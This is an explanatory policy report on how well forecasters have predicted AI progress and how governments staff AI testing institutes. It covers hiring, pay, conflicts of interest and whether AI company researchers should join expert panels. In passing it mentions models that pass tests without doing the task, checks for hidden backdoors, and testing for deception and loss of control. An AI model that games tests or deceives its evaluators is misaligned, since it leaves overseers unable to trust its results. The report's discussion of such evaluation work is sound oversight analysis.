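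A less distinguished group predicted AI progress in 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

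| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These volunteers forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, most of LEAP's panel still expected a score below 32% for the end of 2026.

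The volunteers' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The rating is OpenAI's own assessment of its models, so it does not contradict the disappointing result in Active Site's laboratory.

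Other groups have also been more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions about right overall.

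Long-range forecasts have no such record, and they have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that one large survey of AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had a year before. Framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. In LEAP's spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. LEAP's tenth survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about life expectancy in 2100. Officials can learn from such answers what experts now believe, but nobody will be able to check the forecasts for decades.

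### Forecasts that came too early

Famous predictions, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It was not doing so by that September, according to *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published by the anonymous website Intelligibberish. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Amodei's prediction among four misses. The others are predictions by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger's one hit is the forecast of a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad.

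The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so these five, of which one succeeded, are not a fair sample of anyone's forecasts. Three of the four misses were about AI taking over people's work, which depends on employers, customers and regulators as well as on the technology, while most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about test scores. An official who hears that AI "will do" some job should ask whether the speaker means that a model will be able to do it or that organisations will use a model to do it.

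Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar distinction about *What 2026 Looks Like*, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the coming years. Most of the story's technical predictions held up, such as chatbots turning into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. A government can take a forecaster like this seriously on capabilities without assuming they are equally good at predicting how voters or rival countries will respond.

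A forecaster's reputation is a poor substitute for a track record on the question at hand. Superforecasters made their reputation in geopolitics, then did worse than domain experts at forecasting AI benchmarks but better than virologists at forecasting a virology trial. Hinton is one of the most eminent scientists in AI, but his radiology forecast was still inaccurate.

### Do people at frontier developers predict better?

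Staff at frontier developers see new models weeks or months before anyone else, so they ought to be better at predicting the next release. No published study seems to have tested this by asking them and outsiders the same precise questions. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns chief executives, whose forecasts may differ from those of their researchers.

Todd's comparison is the most favourable to the companies. Over the 18 months it covers, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

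That comparison is rough, because LEAP's panellists gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, while executives choose what to predict, are often vague and have products to sell. Progress was also unusually fast during those 18 months. Someone who always predicts fast progress would seem accurate in such a period even without knowing more than others, and would seem inaccurate in a slowdown.

Some outsiders have forecast AI progress very well. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* before joining OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 in one survey. In that survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the year's questions than those who expected them later, so sharing Silicon Valley's optimism was not an advantage in itself. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work side by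 side can read the same evidence and still disagree sharply about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

Insiders probably do know more about the next few months, because some of what they are predicting already exists on their computers. There is little reason yet to prefer their forecasts for several years ahead, or for AI's effects on society. A government could settle much of this cheaply by asking developers' staff and outside researchers to write down sealed forecasts before each major release, then scoring both. If insiders turned out to have a steady bias, officials could correct for it, as Todd does, and still use their forecasts.

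### What a horizon scan flags and what it misses

All of these studies test forecasts on questions that someone had already chosen. Horizon scanners have the harder job of noticing which questions matter, and the conservation scientists' annual scan has one of the longest records to check. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues in the first scan, from 2009. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had developed widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

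Eleven useful warnings out of 15 is a good result, and the three false alarms did little harm if they led only to some reading and discussion. But Sutherland also led the original scan, so the reviewers were partly assessing their own work. Some issues may also have become prominent partly because a well-known scan had listed them.

The bigger limitation is that scoring only the issues a scan chose leaves out the developments it missed. If 44 developments turned out to matter to conservation over the decade and a scan listed 11 of them, it would have caught a quarter, however high its hit rate. To find the misses, someone has to list the important developments afterwards, preferably without seeing the scan, and then check how many were on it.

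A government that did this for AI should compare the later list with the suggestions its scanners discarded as well as those they published. If an issue was among the discards, the experts noticed it but misjudged it, and the process needs better scoring and debate. If nobody had suggested it, the scanners were reading the wrong sources or had the wrong people, and the group needs new members.

### Why disagreement can make a group more accurate

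Fairness is one reason to want a broad group, but there is also a mathematical one. Suppose that *n* people forecast a number whose true value turns out to be *y*. Call their forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and the average of those forecasts *m*. Then

(*m* − *y*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. Each person's error is the sum of their forecast's difference from the group's average and that average's difference from the truth. When we square and average these errors, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the group's average add up to zero.

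Suppose an AI capability arrives in 2026 and three experts had predicted 2028, 2030 and 2032. The table shows how accurate the group is with different fourth members.

| Forecasts | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, 2030, 2032 | 2030 | 16 | 18.67 | 2.67 |
| The same three and 2024 | 2028.5 | 6.25 | 15 | 8.75 |
| The same three and 2030 | 2030 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
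| The same three and 2044 | 2033.5 | 56.25 | 95 | 38.75 |

If a capability arrives in 2026 and a panel's forecasts cluster around 2030 because its members are all late for the same reason, averaging cancels their individual differences but still gives an answer about four years late. Adding even a hundred more people who say 2030 wouldn't fix this. Adding someone who says 2024 would help far more than adding someone who says 2028, although both are wrong by two years, because the 2024 error is in the opposite direction from the panel's.

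The forecaster who said 2044 adds the most variety and makes the group much worse. Variety reduces the group's error only if it outweighs any rise in the members' own average error, so the formula doesn't justify recruiting people simply because they disagree. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives an example from a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished almost level with the professionals, 0.26 points behind on average, while a team of all 274 programs was 12.08 points behind.

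In recent years, an obvious source of shared error among AI forecasters has been reliance on an outdated trend. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Todd admits that early forecasts in the article's own scorecard often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. An economist, a lawyer and an engineer who all extrapolate from the old trend will make much the same mistake, despite their different professions.

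Officials cannot calculate any of this in advance, because they do not yet know the true date. But they can look for people who rely on different evidence and have erred in different directions. According to Todd, company leaders have tended to predict dates that are too early and superforecasters dates that are too late, so a forecast that draws on both may be better than one from either group alone. Shared habits do even more damage in horizon scanning, because if every scanner reads the same papers, they can all miss the same issue, and averaging their submissions cannot add it.

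## The staff and skills a government needs

An expert panel advises a government for a few days a year. The rest of the time, staff have to run tests, decide what to ask the panel and explain its answers to ministers. A machine learning researcher can do only part of this work, despite being the obvious person to hire.

| Skill | What a government needs it for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
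| Training and testing large models | Bringing out a model's full ability and spotting flawed tests | A poor setup makes a dangerous model look weak |
| Cyber security, biology and chemistry | Judging whether a result would matter outside the test | Officials mistake a good written answer for practical skill |
| Forecasting and foresight | Writing questions that someone can later score | Experts give vague answers and nobody learns who was right |
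| Intelligence assessment | Weighing partial, secret or self-interested evidence | Officials accept or dismiss a company's claims for bad reasons |
| Economics and social science | Working out who will use a capability and whom it will affect | Plans assume that firms adopt whatever a model can do |
| Policy and communication | Turning a finding into choices for a minister | Nobody acts on accurate reports |

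A team that is strong in one of these skills can still be weak in another. A good engineer can raise a model's score by improving the software around it, as AISI did, but may not know whether a laboratory protocol that scores well would work. A virologist would know, but the virologists in the Active Site study made the least accurate forecasts of how well novices would perform.

Intelligence assessment skills are useful even though many AI papers are public, because companies hold much of the best evidence and intelligence analysts are used to asking how people know something and why they are sharing it. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

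Economists and social scientists study questions that capability tests don't cover, such as whether employers will replace staff with AI. In its progress update *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of, describes a new unit on AI and the future of work, with a panel of experts from business and trade unions.

The AI Security Institute also recruits people to explain its work. In its *Strategy Lead* job advert, it seeks a "seasoned Whitehall operator" to translate between technical staff and political audiences. When Jon Day reviewed horizon scanning papers in 2012, he found that few explained what they meant for policy.

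### From one researcher to an institute

When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. Total years are a crude measure of a team, because they count a researcher's fifth year in one subject the same as a first year in a subject nobody else on the team knows.

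The early team drew on academia, non-profits, a private firm and the civil service. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, temporarily lent two of its founders to help design tests of AI's social effects. Outside partners included the cyber security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR. Ollie Ilott, an experienced civil servant from the Prime Minister's private office, directed the taskforce.

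The taskforce became AISI that November. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, including people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from that June, gives a total of about 200 staff, so nearly half do non-technical work. In November the institute still described itself as having "over 100 technical staff", which could mean the team had stopped growing or nobody had updated the number.

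### Recruitment and pay

Ordinary civil service hiring was too slow for the people AISI wanted, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, describes its response in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). UK law normally requires fair and open competition, but the commission can make exceptions. From 2024 the commission piloted "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the selection process. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the commission let AISI make more of these appointments, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

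DSIT also set up a recruitment unit that works like a headhunting firm. Its staff include recruiters from X and Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplements civil service salaries with a "technical talent allowance". A 2025 advert on the job site Jobijoba offered a £145,000 package, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 allowance. According to its *Careers* page, AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which would add about £20,000 here. A policy post in its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* advert paid £40,415 to £48,620, about a third of the technical package. Some specialists may earn as much as the institute's director, whose salary range was £100,000 to £162,500.

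Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI pays less than the private sector. It can attract researchers in other ways, such as access to models before release, influence on policy and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its budget is £66 million a year, or about £330,000 per member of staff, but that has to cover much more than pay.

Higher pay does not remove every obstacle. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an AISI official named Wallich says that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff and slow security clearance can keep experts who are new to the UK out of classified discussions. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but standard Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the stricter Developed Vetting at least ten. A researcher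 who moves from San Francisco could therefore test models for years without being able to discuss some of the threats with intelligence staff.

### Changes at the top

AISI replaced most of its senior leaders in 2026. In June it was advertising for a director and for a scientist to lead the institute as the director's equal (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that Leung would continue to advise the government. By November, the careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as the "former" chief scientist. At the end of that month, the institute's directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from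 AI Security Institute* (2026).

These changes matter for a team that needs to retain knowledge over many years, though they do not show how quickly the other staff leave. AISI expected its new director to stay at least three years, about as long as the institute had existed, but that expectation is not binding.

Some of the experience stayed in government. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, who directed the 2023 taskforce, would lead a new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office.

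### The US and EU teams

The US equivalent of AISI is much smaller. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. At AISI's spending per head, that would pay for roughly 25 people.

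The centre has many tasks to cover with that money. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent agency, NIST, lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparisons of US and foreign systems, checks for hidden backdoors, and work on standards. Other agencies help with the testing, and in March the centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

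CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 officials asked Collin Burns, who had taken the job only days earlier, to resign. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Burns apparently lost the job because of this recent experience at a frontier AI company. The administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the decision may have had more to do with politics than with an ordinary conflict of interest.

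The replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned after three months. As of November, the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. An official there blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The next month, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had instructions to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while supporters hoped the centre would gain influence and money, and both could happen. British MPs wanted their own government's science office moved closer to power for reasons similar to the supporters',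 but a tester who works beside the president's advisers may find it harder to give them bad news.

The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press also says that it has stopped. Members of Congress asked in August why its reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing. The centre has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

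The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI or CAISI, but it began enforcement with a team of only 36 to supervise developers across the whole EU market. That figure may not include everyone in the office who could help, so it can't be fairly compared with AISI's 200. But if the team cannot tell whether a company's documents are complete, the power to demand them will not help much.

### Permanent staff, secondees and outsiders

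No single way of employing people is best on speed, cost, independence and memory.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Independence | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent officials | Slow to hire | Lower pay, long commitment | Few company ties, but they answer to ministers | Best, if people stay |
| Fixed-term specialists | Fast with a hiring exception | High by civil service standards | Depends on their past and next employers | They leave with what they know |
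| Secondees | Fast if their employer agrees | Government and employer can share it | Weak if a frontier developer still employs them | Short |
| Contractors | Fast for a defined task | Often high per day | They may also work for developers | Mostly stays with the firm |
| Outside institutes | Immediate if they have already done the work | Grants or fees | Free of ministers, but may need developers' cooperation | Good, but outside government |

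In September 2023, with a summit eight weeks away, the taskforce could not have relied on permanent recruits alone. Its partners had useful experience, but some of it came from working with or for the companies whose models the taskforce wanted to test. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce, had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model while employed there. Excluding everyone with such a history would have ruled out many of the people who knew how to do the tests.

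A government probably does best with a permanent core staff and a changing group of specialists around it. The core staff should choose the questions, write the final assessment, and keep the test code, raw results and records of rejected signals. Contractors can build a test range, as SpecterOps helped to do for AISI, but government staff need to understand it well enough to notice a setup error. Shared software also lets a team repeat an evaluation after its designer leaves. AISI, for example, runs tests in Inspect, its own open-source tool.

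### Moving between companies and government

Recruits from frontier developers know how their old employers build and test models. They may also have friends there, own shares or hope to return. An official who wants a job at a company might describe a worrying result too gently, and one who leaves could take a competitor's secrets to the new employer. These problems can arise without dishonesty, because a tester may give familiar colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

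Shares in an AI company create a conflict of interest even for a tester who never returns to industry. The tester could lose money if a bad test result delays the company's release, and could gain if a competitor gets a bad result. Under the UK's Civil Service Management Code, officials must declare shareholdings that their work could affect, but declaring shares does not remove the incentive. Selling them would, though shares in private companies can be hard to sell. The remaining option is to keep the tester away from tests of that company and its competitors, which in a small team could mean losing the best tester for the most important work.

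The taskforce said its appointees would follow DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government. Those rules, the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave and to others normally for one year. Most people need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years or have had access to its competitors' sensitive information.

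An AISI researcher who had tested OpenAI's models would need permission to join Anthropic, because of what they had learned about a competitor, or to join OpenAI, because they had dealt with the company officially. The department could approve the move, impose a waiting period, or bar the researcher from particular work or from lobbying the government. The most senior officials generally face a two-year lobbying ban, and permanent secretaries, who run departments, normally wait at least three months before starting a new job.

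DSIT decides the cases of all but its most senior staff, even though it relies on the same companies' goodwill to get models for testing. The list of people covered also does not mention outsiders on secondment to government, so their contracts should set out equivalent terms.

The government is reconsidering its rules on post-government employment. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports the view of the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog. In September the Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments apply the rules to staff below the most senior levels, and in November it recommended changes to the rules for senior staff. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presents reform as part of opening up the civil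 service.

Long waiting periods would work poorly for technical staff. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow almost 50-fold in two years, so a researcher who spent those two years away from the field would return with badly outdated skills. Many researchers would refuse to join the government if they faced such a wait. Commercial secrets also lose some of their value in that time. A short paid wait, followed by a ban on lobbying and on work involving particular secrets, would protect most of what matters and deter fewer recruits.

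Rules about leaving government do not cover people who take a company job while still in a public post. Matt Clifford, a vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023, was also the founding chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford left ARIA in September after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic. Clifford said he resigned to keep that job from becoming a distraction. An approval process that dealt with the conflict before he took the job would have prevented the dispute.

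### What a small country can do

Few countries can afford 100 technical staff, and most do not need that many because governments can divide up the testing. One team could specialise in cyber security, for example, and another in how models behave in its country's languages. AISI chairs an international network for measuring and evaluating AI, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Several of these organisations use Inspect, which makes it easier to repeat one another's tests.

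A small country can also rely on its partners' findings, but those partners may lose access to new models. Britain's AISI went without new models for 17 days in autumn 2026, and a country that depended on its results would have had nothing new during that time. Small countries should therefore have more than one source. Partners may also be unable to share findings that contain company secrets.

The country still needs people who can question what it receives. For instance, they should ask how much computing power the testers used and whether the test had weaknesses like those of AISI's Zero Energy range.

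Staff can practise without any company's permission by running a partner's test on open-weight models. These models lag behind the most advanced ones, so the test would detect new capabilities late.

Two or three technical specialists, an intelligence analyst and a policy official would be a reasonable start, with university scientists on call for biology and chemistry. Even one specialist can have an effect. The taskforce credited Rajkumar, DSIT's only frontier researcher in early 2023, with materially influencing many of the UK's early investments in AI safety. But one person can resign, so a small country should hire at least two people who can read a test report critically.

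## Whether researchers from AI companies should sit on expert groups

A government that cannot recruit enough frontier researchers can instead invite people who still work at AI companies to join its expert groups, which is cheaper. International bodies disagree about whether this is wise. The EU keeps AI companies' staff off its Scientific Panel, the UN has appointed several to its panel, and the OECD chose an IBM researcher to help lead its group on the future of AI.

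### What a company researcher could add

The argument for including company researchers has three premises. Company researchers see important results before anyone else, they have practical knowledge that published papers leave out, and governments cannot get early access to the results or the practical knowledge any other way. If all three are true, a group without company researchers will learn of new capabilities late and misread some of its evidence.

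Company researchers see results early. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. But researchers are seldom free to describe what they see, because developers treat unreleased models as trade secrets and an expert group may include people with ties to a competitor. If an employer agreed to the disclosure, it could brief officials directly, as Anthropic did in Washington, without anyone needing a seat on a panel.

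At a March 2025 meeting of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, Anthropic's head of product public policy demonstrated how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could analyse legislation and draft emails for congressional staff (OECD, 2025). Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier, so any member of the group could already have tried it. The demonstration gives some idea of what companies are willing to share. A researcher might have said more than someone who works on policy, but Anthropic could still have limited what they shared.

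Company researchers can sometimes help without revealing secrets. For example, one might tell a panel that a test result looks too low and that the test should be repeated with more computing power. This advice could be very useful, but the panel would have to take it on trust because the researcher could not explain the reason for it.

The claim about company researchers' practical knowledge is stronger. Papers rarely describe the attempts that failed or how many weeks of tuning went into a score. People who train models also know how a model may pass a test without doing the task, which METR's reviewers have to look out for.

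In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the US, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. One of their interviewees, a former congressional staffer, recalled a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that suited the company. A panel that listens to company researchers should expect the same mixture.

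### Who else could supply it

Government testers, where they exist, are the best alternative to company researchers. Britain's AISI employs people who used to work at frontier developers, and British officials can ask them whether a result looks suspicious. The claim that only company researchers can help is therefore weak in Britain, but it is stronger for the UN and most other countries, which have no comparable laboratory.

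Independent evaluators also learn a lot inside companies, but they depend on the companies' permission. METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic was published with heavy redactions. An evaluator's public account may therefore leave out the same things as an employee's.

Former employees of AI companies no longer have a manager there to please, although their confidentiality agreements may still bind them. Some already sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. At least three of the 60 members listed by the European Commission used to work for frontier developers: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. That count covers only well-known careers, so the true number may be higher. Other members study or test frontier models from outside the companies. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of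 deception, and Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026).

Some of what former employees know goes out of date quickly. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Since then, the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about six times, based on METR's trend since 2023, so first-hand experience of 2024's models is now of limited use. Knowledge of how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release probably stays useful for longer.

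On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on AI that improves itself, how well people can monitor models, and incidents in which people lost control of them. The panel could take up these subjects without a current company employee, but it may have needed one, or the AI Office's legal powers, to learn what had happened inside the companies.

Company researchers see results first, but joining an expert group does not free them to discuss those results. They also have practical knowledge, though how much a group needs it depends on whether the group can consult testers and former employees.

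### Money, agendas and borrowed evidence

Company researchers often own shares in their employer. Suppose one has shares worth £2 million and a warning from the panel would cut the company's value by 5%. Supporting the warning would cost that person £100,000.

This interest is hard to correct for because it can bias employees in different directions. A company gains when officials believe its models are powerful and when they believe its models are safe, so an employee may exaggerate capabilities and play down risks. People usually give more weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests, but such statements are hard to recognise in AI. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview looked like one, yet Schneier saw it as publicity.

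Company researchers also influence which risks a group studies. This is especially important in horizon scanning, because scanners find little that they don't look for. Someone who builds models may sincerely believe that the main danger is what the next model will be able to do, and think less about how employers or the police use the current one. A British policy expert told Wei and colleagues that companies host workshops for policymakers partly to influence which harms they see as most important.

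At the OECD meeting, some experts wanted the group's scenarios to cover politics, economics and how widely people would use AI. Others suggested focusing on the capabilities of frontier models and leaving use and access until later. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone from a frontier developer argued for the narrower plan. That plan may well have come from academics, and there are good arguments for it, such as making the scenarios easier to compare.

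Keeping company staff off a panel would not end its dependence on companies' evidence, even if every member were a professor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products, and also pay for much of the research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies had a higher citation impact, were more insular and had a stronger bias towards recent work than other papers. The extra citations do not prove that the money distorted anything, because companies may choose to fund the best-known researchers. Still, panellists who start with the most cited papers will read a lot of research that companies paid for.

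### What studies of industry influence have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the US. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. That definition excludes failed lobbying and bad policies that companies had nothing to do with.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, and in 13 they named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Influence over academics came up in ten interviews, companies' control of information in nine, and status, meaning the deference that officials show to technical experts and famous executives, in seven. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many worried about how much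 influence companies had.

These are opinions from a small group, and the method may have affected them. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this makes it easier to agree that a channel exists. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so nobody gave the companies' side. The interviews also took place before the EU had begun to enforce its AI Act. The opinions are best read as a list of things to watch for, from people who had seen policymaking firsthand.

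Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

Two researchers read each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and shared none on 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed or dropped the label. That is a reasonable way to produce a final list, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could get quite different counts.

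The choice of articles mattered even more. Twenty-five came from a discussion forum where the researchers shared stories about AI regulation, and 75 came from a structured search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24% and 5%. Journalists can also report only the influence they discover, and they can easily miss advice given inside a closed expert group. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so the study is better evidence of the range of tactics companies use than of whether those tactics succeed.

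Research on disclosure is more directly useful to anyone setting up a panel. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that around half of papers had ties to industry, but only about one in five disclosed them. After also counting reviewers' and editors' ties, the researchers concluded that only one paper in five was likely to have been independent throughout. Social media research may differ from AI research, but AI policy has at least one similar example. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), an article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

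None of these studies compared expert groups that included company researchers with groups that did not. A government could use the IDEA protocol to test the effect. If independent members moved sharply towards the company researchers' view between their first and second estimates, the organiser could check whether they had heard new evidence or had deferred to the company researchers. The organiser could also publish the result with and without the company researchers' estimates. If eight independent members gave an average risk of 20% and two company researchers gave an average of 5%, the overall average would be 17%, three percentage points lower than the independent members' average.

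### The rules in the EU, the UN and the OECD

| | EU Scientific Panel | UN scientific panel | OECD group on AI futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company staff | Barred if the tie could affect their independence | Allowed, in a personal capacity | Allowed, including as co-chair |
| Declarations of interest | Public, and cover close family | Required, but the founding resolution does not make them public | None in the March 2025 meeting summary |
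| Standing aside | The Commission considers conflicts before assigning each task | No rule in the founding resolution | None in the March 2025 meeting summary |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars anyone who has a job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without that last phrase, the rule would exclude everyone who pays for ChatGPT, since they have a contract with OpenAI. The phrase also matters to independent evaluators, who often need an agreement with a developer before they can test a model.

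The EU rule covers providers of any AI system, so it could exclude a researcher at a small firm that sells software for reading X-rays, even though the firm has little stake in frontier AI.

However, it does not automatically exclude former employees who have kept their shares. They would have to declare the shares, and the Commission could keep them off particular tasks. The AI Act itself, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also forbids members to take instructions from anyone and requires the AI Office to manage conflicts of interest.

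Before the Commission chose the panel, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to look for flaws in models. It considered this acceptable if enough other members had no such ties. That is sensible for grants and past work, but a current salary is different because the employer can stop paying it if it dislikes the panel's conclusions.

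The UN's rules are more permissive. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes UN employees but not employees of AI companies. It requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed, and it allows no more than two members from the same organisation. The UN argues in its *FAQ* that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel's advice independent.

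Members who serve in a personal capacity do not speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them. Disclosure helps other members judge what they hear, but the public cannot do the same unless somebody publishes the declarations. The resolution also sets no rule for when a member with a conflict should leave the room, although the panel could make its own.

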